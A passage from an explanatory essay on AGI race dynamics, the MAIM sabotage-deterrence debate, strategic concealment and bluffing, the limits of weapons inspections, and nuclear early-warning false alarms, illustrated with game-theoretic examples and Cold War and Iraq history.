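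The payoffs that advocates of racing have in mind show most clearly what the threat has to achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which rejects their view, writes it as a prisoner's dilemma with P = 3, F = 4, W = 2 and S = 0. The paper uses only the order of these numbers, but their sizes also allow a rough calculation. Suppose a racing state expects sabotage to lower its payoff by the same amount whether or not its rival is also racing.

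| Expected cost of sabotage | P − F | W − S | p* | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | None | Racing |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Racing |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Holding back |
| Above 2 | Above 1 | Below 0 | None | Holding back |

The expected cost of sabotage is the damage multiplied by the chance that the rival carries it out. An expected cost above 1 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but it has to exceed 1.5 before restraint is also the safer choice. (If sabotage also rescued the state that had held back, S would rise and a weaker threat would be enough.) To exceed 1.5, a cyberattack that costs the racer 2 must be more than 75% likely, while a missile campaign that costs it 15 need only be more than 10% likely. A threat of mild sabotage is easy to believe but may be too weak to deter, while a threat of severe sabotage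 is strong enough but may be hard to believe.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the proposal into three predictions, with the United States as the leader in artificial superintelligence (ASI) and China as the saboteur. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to be almost powerless if only the United States has ASI. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American work by at least six months, through cyberattack, covert damage, assassination or worse. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three predictions come true is therefore about 25%.

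He separates this forecast from the question of whether anyone should want MAIM. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is nearly impossible to align with human aims without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more afraid of nuclear escalation may not accept that risk.

### Credibility, red lines and haste

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. He argues that neither can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe. Delaney counters that advanced computing is currently very centralised and that a saboteur doesn't have to destroy it. China could plant malicious code in American models, or claim to have done so, and the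 United States might then not trust them for military work. He accepts, though, that dispersed training and underground data centres could make an attack less effective.

A state also has no obvious moment to strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that MAD rested on a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI capabilities grow gradually. Delaney suggests that a state could expand its data centres and training runs in small steps without ever giving its rival a clear occasion to act. Even the point at which AI systems begin to improve themselves may be unclear. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. It concludes that MAIM in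 its original form does not meet them.

Delaney collects two replies. The first is that vague lines can deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would otherwise be. The second is that a state that begins with small acts of sabotage shows its rival where the line is while there is still time to negotiate. The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because a NATO country that lets one intruder go can respond to the next, while a government that lets the decisive training run go may get no further chance. The government therefore has a reason to set its own line early and to act on thin evidence.

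A state's evidence about its rival's capability may well be thin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that seeing them is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Delaney expects China to follow American work closely, partly because he thinks American laboratories won't be secure enough to prevent it. But he notes that predicting a new technology's effects is much harder than spying on its development, and that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A state that realized late that it had underestimated the technology would have little time for small warnings.

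Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. A side that finishes its superintelligence before it is attacked can prevent the attack, so it gains by sprinting at the end, and its rival gains by attacking before the sprint. This is the same undercutting as in Fudenberg and Tirole's race, with dates of attack in place of dates of adoption. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

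Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage even if no one had proposed a doctrine for it, so the useful work lies in measures that make those threats less dangerous. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the measures would work. A government that announces a doctrine of sabotage may also make its rival more afraid.

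Some of the measures are awkward for the state that adopts them. Delaney's list for supporters of MAIM includes building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and need not resort to missiles. Weak security might also calm a rival because, if China can steal the leading models, it may never fall far enough behind to need an attack. But the United States would have to deliberately give up part of its lead.

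### If the prize is decisive, so is the motive to attack

Most arguments for winning the race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption but argue that it counts against racing, because it gives a rival strong reason to stop the leader by force. *The Manhattan Trap* identifies three ways the leader might avoid this danger: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can win. The first contradicts the reason for racing, which is that rivals understand the advantage and want it. A project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the leader might lose it.

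Nuclear weapons may not deter such an attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might expect to keep a limited strike with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons from escalating, and might prefer the risk of escalation to certain, permanent inferiority. They call this attack preemptive, but by the definitions used here it is preventive, because the victim isn't about to attack. Their argument holds only if the attacker believes, rightly or wrongly, that the victim will show restraint while losing what both regard as the most important contest in history.

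They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race, so inspection could restrain both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view. They accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and note that a state's own choices affect what its rival does. They also expect preventive war to be more likely if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, which is the problem Powell describes.

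Calling the race a stag hunt does not settle how much trust it requires. In the table above, a sabotage cost of 1.25 produces a stag hunt in which a 26% suspicion is enough to restart the race. The argument therefore depends heavily on inspection, and experts disagree about whether inspection is possible. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and inspection has worked under those conditions before. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost the same and inspectors could check one only by exposing secrets about the other.

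Vaynman and Volpe's claim is about AI in general, which a state can fit into almost any weapon, while Katzke and Futerman's is about one enormous project. An inspector who couldn't tell what a model was for might still identify the decisive project by counting the chips used for training, if that project needed far more of them than ordinary business did.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND is less hopeful about the basic game. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but whatever one side does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both sabotage. In MAIM, by contrast, sabotage is meant to remain only a threat. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough.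 Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete.

Repeated play usually helps cooperation, as it did in the model of Abraham and colleagues when AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. A wonder weapon can remove that benefit, because a side that wins decisively need not fear punishment in later rounds. In Root's work, cooperation becomes possible once he includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others. The two governments might then work together to keep others from getting the technology, even while they distrust each other.

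### Making second place survivable

A declining state attacks because it expects coming second to be intolerable. The alternative to threatening the leader is therefore to make second place safer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against the new military capabilities that AI may give its adversaries. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever leads, rather than to win the race or slow it, and is inspired by the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

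Such measures mainly raise S, the payoff to a side that holds back while its rival continues. They also lower F for an attacker, because striking a resilient industry achieves less. MAIM changes the racer's payoffs and requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, so the two strategies conflict over how well protected data centres should be.

Mazarr proposes something close to Rideout. The two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch those programmes closely, stay roughly level in the technology and prepare their societies for attacks and accidents involving AI. He admits that the governments trust each other too little for the promises to do much alone. Staying level may matter more than the promises, because it prevents the large, sudden shift in power that makes a promise worthless in Powell's model. It also gives both sides a reason to hurry, which Mazarr accepts.

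Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection sorts the ways of averting attacks on AI programmes into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or reward. Protection is difficult because an AI industry offers so many targets that a defender who leaves a few exposed may gain little by guarding the rest. Some attacks also require so few resources that an enemy might try them even with a tiny chance of success. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which is easy after a missile strike but may be impossible after subtle sabotage. A threat to retaliate in kind would also do little to deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly let its own AI industry be destroyed in return for destroying the leader's.

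The approaches can also conflict, since a state can't both protect its data centres from attack and reassure rivals by leaving them easy to destroy. Mueller finds that better ways of tracing attacks to their source have no such drawback. Protection is nearly as good, because a concrete roof over a data centre gives its owner little power to attack anyone, although it costs money and may slow the work.

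A rival may also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results through espionage and put them to better use. Sabotaging the American project would then only delay the results China hoped to copy.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

All this reasoning assumes a large shift in power. Fearon argues in his 2025 chapter that AGI would not cause one between nuclear powers. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it, because it could destroy cities in return. An AGI that multiplied American wealth and perfected American drones would not change this. Its owner would need either to disarm an opponent in a single strike or to build an almost perfect defence to cancel the effect of nuclear weapons.

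To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence could hardly estimate the chances of success reliably. The rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and choose its moves at random. A perfect missile shield would have to stop weapons that change course in flight, and a desperate state could instead smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon allows one exception, an AGI able to control the minds of a country's leaders. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most pressing problems.

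If he is right, the declining state in Powell's example has much less to fear. Its prospects might fall to 0.5 instead of 0.1, and a deal would remain possible. The case for racing would weaken for the same reason. Delaney takes this argument seriously but still thinks it more likely than not that China will expect to lose nearly everything. He adds that a dominant United States might decide against crushing China because its own losses would be too great, especially if some Chinese missiles survived.

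Fearon's case is strongest when the weaker side has time to respond. Hiding submarines better, dispersing launchers and rebuilding communications can take years, and he concedes that a new AI capability could weaken an existing force. Even then, he doubts a leader would launch a planned first strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike, and he thinks arms races to restore the ability to retaliate would also be dangerous.

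A central disagreement is therefore over how fast the change will come. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, in some fields long before others, with years of testing and manufacturing between an invention and its use. No single moment would then offer total dominance. Vaynman and Volpe similarly expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. But a leader that had automated its AI research might pull ahead quickly, which Delaney lists among the reasons to expect a decisive lead. He adds that the danger of an attack is greatest if the rise takes months or years, because China might have no time to notice a very fast rise, and a very slow one might produce no lead.

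In the same collection, Sarah Kreps instead thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what a rival has, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. A faster race may reduce the years of uncertainty, but it also makes power shift more abruptly, which worsens the commitment problem. In Powell's model, a decline that is harmless over 23 periods causes war if it happens in one.

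Governments will act on their beliefs about AGI, and Mueller considers those beliefs more important than the technology itself. He advises the United States, while it leads, not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that what the US government says has little influence compared with what AI companies say, and they attract investment by making such claims.

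## Hiding, denying and feigning possession

How threatened a government feels depends partly on what its rival lets it see. A state with a decisive capability can display or hide it, while a state without one can admit that, pretend to have one, or leave others uncertain. Any of these choices can move the other side's estimate of the danger across the threshold at which it would strike, sometimes in the wrong direction.

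### When a holder reveals what it has

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but a rogue American general attacks before the Soviets have told anyone about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a real problem. Most weapons still work when the enemy knows about them, but what Green and Long call a clandestine capability depends on a weakness the enemy could repair, such as a software flaw. The enemy may not believe in the capability without proof, but proof would show it what to fix. The sabotage threats behind MAIM have the same problem, because a state that points to the malicious code it has hidden in a rival's systems helps the rival remove it.

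Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to take that risk when they could replace the capability and when the rival may struggle to counter it. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an *International Security* podcast, Austin Long gives the example of American submarine tracking. In the 1960s the United States could follow Soviet missile submarines. It kept this closely secret because the tracking gave it a warning of war that it could hardly get in any other way, and because it expected the Soviet Union to find a remedy easily. After the American naval spy John Walker betrayed the secret, the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the capability, and American admirals discussed it openly in Congress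 because they believed the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quieter submarines.

Long thinks this openness helped persuade the Soviet Union that it could not win the competition. It may also have had a more dangerous effect, because a government that learns its submarines are exposed has more to lose by waiting in a crisis, which lowers both its S and its threshold for striking.

Long sees less value in revealing such a capability during a crisis. The rival may back down, repair the weakness and revive the dispute two years later, unless the holder has secured a lasting political gain by then. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, is more hopeful about revealing capabilities in a crisis. He thinks a state might reveal a secret capability instead of taking military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

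A holder can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were real, but apparently fed Soviet intelligence false details about the technology. Green and Long cite a 1988 assessment in which the CIA found no sign of a Soviet system able to counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure and adds that total secrecy also has a military drawback, because crews who can never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly in war.

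### Why a strong side may feign weakness

In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China wanted to stop them, but it hid the army that might have deterred them. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers crossed into Korea, marching at night and hiding by day, under orders to stand still if an aircraft passed over. In late November, American commanders estimated that they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers. They launched an offensive that was supposed to end the war by Christmas, but the Chinese counterattack defeated it.

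Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, since a conspicuous early entry might have satisfied China without a war against the United States. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains it with a model in which a strong state must convince its opponent that it is strong to get good terms, but will do better if bargaining fails and the opponent thinks it is weak.

In his model, a challenger makes a demand. If its opponent rejects the demand, the two go to war, but the opponent can pay to mobilise more forces before the fighting starts. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and extra mobilisation costs another 10. A strong challenger wins 90% of the time against an unprepared opponent and 70% against a prepared one, while a weak challenger wins 20% and 14% of the time. The opponent would therefore pay to mobilise against a challenger it knew was strong, but not against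 one it knew was weak. At first, it thinks the two types are equally likely.

These numbers allow an equilibrium in which a weak challenger always asks for 50. A strong one asks for 90 in 60% of cases, which reveals its strength. The opponent then mobilises and fights 93% of the time, and the challenger can expect 62. In the other 40% of cases, the strong challenger feigns weakness by asking for 50. The opponent accepts this demand 60% of the time and otherwise fights unprepared. Such a fight is worth 80 to the challenger, so it can again expect 62 on average. If it feigned weakness more often, a demand for 50 would alarm the opponent into mobilising.

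In this example the challenger would rather have its modest demand rejected than accepted. Slantchev also finds that such feints become rarer the more the opponent stands to lose by being unprepared, because the opponent then mobilises on weaker suspicion.

In the model, a strong state may deliberately avoid sending a costly signal of its resolve, so the absence of one is not reliable evidence that the state won't fight. American officials took China's failure to send such a signal as evidence that it was not determined to fight in Korea. Historians still dispute the Korean case. Some think China's threats were credible and Washington dismissed them, while others think China wanted the war. China also had a simpler reason to hide its troops, since American aircraft could have bombed them on the march.

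### A bluff that strengthened the other side

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". Early in 1960 an American intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only a handful by then.

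President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights over Soviet territory. But he could not publish them without revealing the flights, so John Kennedy could campaign on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs helped to bring the American estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25 in September 1961. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first.

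Khrushchev's bluff may have made Western governments somewhat more cautious, but it also encouraged them to arm against missiles he didn't have. When the bluff collapsed, he was further behind than before. Many historians think he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to close the real gap, which favoured the United States.

A bluff can also be dangerous before anyone exposes it. It makes the rival expect to lose more by waiting to be hit, but gives the bluffer no means of surviving a preemptive attack.

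### What a denial is worth

A state that lacks the capability can say so, but so can a state that has it, just as a state planning to attack can promise peace in Aumann's argument. Suppose one rival in five has a decisive capability and would use it to strike, while the others have nothing to strike with. If denial carries no penalty, every rival denies having the capability, and a government that hears the denial should still put the chance of attack at 20%. When *a* is 6, the government strikes only if that chance is above 25%, so it waits.

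Now suppose half the non-holders prove that they lack the capability, perhaps by admitting inspectors. The other half can't, because their records are poor or an inspection would expose unrelated secrets. Out of 100 rivals, 40 clear themselves. Of the 60 that remain silent, 20 are holders. A silent rival therefore has a one-third chance of being a holder, which is above the threshold, so the government strikes.

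| Non-holders able to prove it | Rivals cleared, out of 100 | Rivals silent | Chance that a silent rival is a holder | Non-holders attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 16 | 84 | 24% | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 33% | 40 |
| 90% | 72 | 28 | 71% | 8 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0 |

Inspection clears some non-holders but makes the rest look guilty, although nothing about them has changed. This harm to the remaining non-holders starts once more than a quarter of all non-holders can prove they possess nothing. It is worst just above that threshold and disappears only if every non-holder can take part in inspections.

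The inspecting government still gains. When *a* is 6, it gets 10 from peace, 8 from striking a rival that waits, 0 if both strike and −6 if it waits and is struck. If nobody can prove anything, it waits and averages 6.8. If half the non-holders can clear themselves, it gets 10 from each of the 40 cleared rivals, 8 from each of the 40 silent non-holders it attacks and 0 from each of the 20 holders, an average of 7.2. The non-holders' average falls from 10 to 2 because the government now attacks half of them. A government that designs an inspection scheme around its own needs may therefore overlook most of the damage. Making proof easier for states with bad records or legitimate secrets would help more than praising those that can already provide it.

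### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

In the cases considered so far, a state could safely prove absence because the other government preferred peace with a harmless rival to attacking it. If the other government would rather attack a harmless rival, the same proof encourages it to do so.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small one that may secretly try to build advanced weapons. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that will attack only if it thinks the small power is unarmed. Most small powers want weapons for self-defence, but a few, which the paper calls "crazy", might share them with terrorists. Inspectors can establish without error whether a small power has weapons, but not what kind of government it has.

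An armed small power will not necessarily reveal its weapons to deter opportunists, because the big power may conclude that a government which reveals them is one of the dangerous few, and attack for that reason. If every armed small power did reveal its weapons, silence would amount to an admission of weakness, a result game theorists call unravelling. The model always has one equilibrium with full disclosure and another with none.

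In a numerical example, the big power's payoff from attacking an unarmed small power is equally likely to be any value from −5 to 5. The small power's weapons reduce an attacker's payoff by 6. If the big power leaves an armed small power alone, it loses 1 if the small power is normal and 7 if it is the one in ten that might share its weapons. An attack reduces the small power's payoff by 10 if it is unarmed and by 2 if it is armed. Trying to build weapons reduces its payoff by 2.56 and succeeds 80% of the time.

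| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 6% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 40% |

When small powers disclose whether they are armed, being unarmed is so dangerous that they all try to arm. Under ambiguity, the big power's doubt about who is armed protects those that don't try, and only three in ten normal small powers do. None of these normal powers would gain by revealing whether it is armed. An unarmed one would raise its risk of attack from 40% to 50%, and an armed one would raise it from 40% to 60% because the big power would take it for a dangerous type.

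In this case every type of big power does better under ambiguity because it faces fewer weapons. The small power does slightly worse, with an average payoff of −4 instead of −3.7, because opportunists sometimes attack it by mistake when it is armed. Attacks are also more common overall, at 40% compared with about 15%, so ambiguity can limit the spread of weapons without producing peace.

Baliga and Sjöström find that inspections can do harm even when they are perfect and nearly free, whereas the usual complaint is that they are intrusive or unreliable. The harm arises because the big power cannot promise to leave a small one alone after learning that it is defenceless. It comes close to making that promise by not inspecting. When weapons are expensive enough that small powers would not build them even under full disclosure, inspection does no harm and the conventional case for it holds. When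 weapons are cheap, small powers are likely to build them anyway, so at least some opportunists gain from knowing who has succeeded.

In a third equilibrium, the big power demands inspections only some of the time. Some opportunists send a tough message, after which every small power tries to arm and those that succeed let inspectors in. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message because neither needs the information and both want a weakly armed neighbour. This equilibrium exists only if hawks are rare enough for small powers to trust the conciliatory message.

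*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models uncertainty that states create themselves. Two states begin with no secrets, choose how much to arm, and then bargain. Across a large class of models, each has an incentive to keep the other guessing, even though this creates a risk of war. A fully predictable choice would be hard to sustain. If a rival were certain that a state had armed heavily and made concessions accordingly, the state could secretly not arm and save the money. If the rival were certain that the state had not armed, the rival would press its demands, and the state would wish it had armed. Better communication would not remove this uncertainty, because the states have reasons to create it.

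Israel's nuclear policy is the best-known real case of ambiguity. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s it has said only that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East, and in 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that let it keep silent. Baliga and Sjöström cite the view that this policy deters enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. Unlike in the models, however, few governments have seriously doubted that the weapons exist, especially after an Israeli technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of the Dimona nuclear site to a British newspaper in 1986. Israel withholds an official statement, which would put pressure on its neighbours and allies to respond.

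### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the United Nations made giving them up a condition of lifting sanctions. Saddam Hussein's government hid part of its programmes from the UN inspectors and secretly destroyed much of its stock that year, keeping few records. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, he did so because he feared that the inspectors would catch him. Charles Duelfer's final report on the American-led search after the 2003 invasion found that Iraq had held no militarily significant stocks between the two wars.

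By the late 1990s, Saddam was mainly hiding the fact that he had no banned weapons. He told the United Nations that he had none, but he didn't want Iran to be sure of it. The Arms Control Association reported Duelfer's statement that Saddam credited chemical weapons with saving Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and thought his arsenal had deterred the United States from overthrowing him in 1991. Saddam also kept the truth from his own side, and RFE/RL reported Duelfer's finding that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons. When he told his inner circle the truth, somebody suggested removing all doubt abroad. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account that he refused because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack.

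That makes Iraq's behavior look like a deliberate bluff that was aimed at one enemy but believed by another. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes a government with fewer good options. Each new admission about past weapons proved that Iraq had lied, which made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leadership also had trouble getting officials to carry out its policy. Some of the evasiveness that foreign governments read as guilt may therefore have come from fear and confusion among subordinates rather than from strategy.

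Proof that Iraq was not arming might not have prevented the invasion either. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) contrasts this "security school" with a "hegemony school", which holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the security school is right, the United States was an unusual opportunist that attacked because it thought its opponent was arming, and convincing evidence to the contrary might have stopped it. The United States was closer to a hawk if the hegemony school is right, and inspectors could have made little difference.

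### Whether a faster race would bring clarity

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more open race to AGI because she thinks this kind of doubt is dangerous. She expects the uncertain period before AGI to last 15 to 30 years if nothing shortens it. Outsiders can count missiles, but they rarely see the data, code and private computer clusters behind progress in AI. She compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

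Under the limited openness she has in mind, rivals could follow test results, the scale of training and electricity use, but governments would not have to publish their models. AGI might then help calm crises, because it could simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and governments that used similar simulations might come to expect similar consequences.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objects in the same collection that speed is itself the danger. He points out that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. He adds that outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model, when they might once have had months. States that cut corners in this way would also obtain stolen models more easily, since the companies could not yet keep out determined foreign spies.

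The two also disagree about dates. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, a faster race could shorten the period of ambiguity by only a few years, and it would still have the drawbacks of haste.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, and a race makes openness harder. She accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival hides. Her Cold War comparison also supports her argument less than it seems to. Satellites had largely ended American uncertainty about the number of Soviet missiles a year before the Cuban crisis, the most dangerous of the Cold War. By then each side had a better idea of what the other possessed, and the side that was behind had a reason to try to close the gap.

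### What inspectors can establish about absence

Inspectors can prove that a rival has a weapon by finding it, but a search that finds nothing only makes it less likely that the rival has one. Suppose an inspection would detect a hidden weapon 80% of the time. If a government first thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has one, a clean report lowers this to about 5%. If it begins at 90%, the same report leaves it at 64%, still far above the 25% threshold. Three clean reports in a row would bring it below the threshold, but only if they were independent. They wouldn't be if the inspectors missed the same building each time because they didn't know it existed.

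This may be why the inspections of 2002 and 2003 changed so few minds in Washington. UN teams carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles, but officials who were already convinced could take this as evidence that the weapons were well hidden. Duelfer later called Iraq's decision to let the inspectors in a "key indicator" that it had no large stocks, according to PBS (2004). His own search lasted more than a year in an occupied country, with no government left to obstruct it, but his report still allowed for a small possibility that weapons remained, as the British Iraq Inquiry noted.

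Inspectors who report no weapons programme can also be wrong. American scientists visited Dimona several times in the 1960s and found no weapons programme. By most accounts, Israel had hidden the underground plant where it separated plutonium.

South Africa showed more convincingly than Iraq that it had disarmed. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. When it admitted this in 1993, it gave the IAEA access to its sites and production records. The agency then compared the enriched uranium that the plants should have produced with the amount in storage, and found the two broadly consistent. Such accounts always have a margin of error, but they limit how much could be missing. Iraq had lost much of the equivalent evidence in 1991, when it destroyed its weapons without witnesses.

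Material accounts of this kind work because uranium is scarce, hard to make and impossible to duplicate, whereas computer code, as Kreps points out, can be copied and concealed. Inspectors might be able to show that a state never had enough chips running to train a particular model. But if the state did train it, inspectors could watch engineers erase every known copy and still not know whether another existed.

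## Short warning times, false alarms and forces that can survive an attack

A government that sees signs of an attack may have only minutes to decide what to do, and how long it can wait depends on how well its forces would survive. If its missiles are safe at sea or deep underground, it can wait for the first explosions before deciding. If the attack would destroy them, it must fire them while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, a policy that planners call launch on warning. Vulnerable forces therefore lower S, the payoff for waiting and being struck, and leave less time to find out whether an attack is really coming.

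### How many minutes a leader has

A Soviet missile fired from a silo would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could have taken less. Senators Hart and Goldwater reported this in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), their investigation of a series of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) gives the warning times of successive American systems.

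| System | In use from | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range radars in the far north | Early 1960s | About 15 minutes |
| Radars watching for submarine missiles near the coast | Mid-to-late 1960s | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Satellites that detect the heat of a launch | About 1970 | 25 to 30 minutes |

The president would not get all of this time, because officers have to assess the warning first. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If a submarine fired from close to the coast, the entire warning time might be no longer than that. Hart and Goldwater added that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts on the ground, so the system would work fully for only the first few minutes.

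### Two ways to be wrong

A government that receives a warning can make either of two mistakes, as Schelling explained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). It can respond to a false alarm and start a war, or it can ignore a real attack and lose the forces it needs to retaliate. Reacting faster reduces the risk of the second mistake but increases the risk of the first.

Engineers face the same choice when they set a sensor's sensitivity. American satellites compared the heat they detected with the heat of earlier Soviet launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. A sensor set to catch every launch will also pick up many of these. In 1979, American duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America.

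Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is also 1 in 1,000, a million days would produce about 990 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm means about a 50% chance of attack. In calmer times, when the daily chance is 1 in 100,000, a million days would produce about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so the same alarm means about a 1% chance of attack.

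The right decision at a 50% chance depends on the first-strike advantage, *a*. In the running example, the striking threshold is 75% when *a* is 2, so the government should wait. When *a* is 6, the threshold is 25%, so it should launch.

Changing the sensor's setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If engineers set it to detect 99.9% of attacks, with a false alarm every 100 days, an alarm in the tense period has only a 9% chance of being real. If they cut false alarms to one every 10,000 days, that chance rises to 90%, but the sensor misses one attack in ten.

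A second sensor helps far more, if there is time to check it. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm when someone checks it.

| Daily chance of attack | After the first alarm | If the second sensor is silent | If the second sensor confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |

If the second sensor detected nothing, waiting would be right even when *a* is 6. But radars detect a missile minutes after satellites do, so a government whose forces can't wait that long has to act on the first alarm.

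The table also assumes that the two sensors fail independently. To make this more likely, the American system pairs satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which track solid objects. But if both sets of data pass through the same faulty computer, a second alarm may provide no further evidence of an attack.

### Four false alarms

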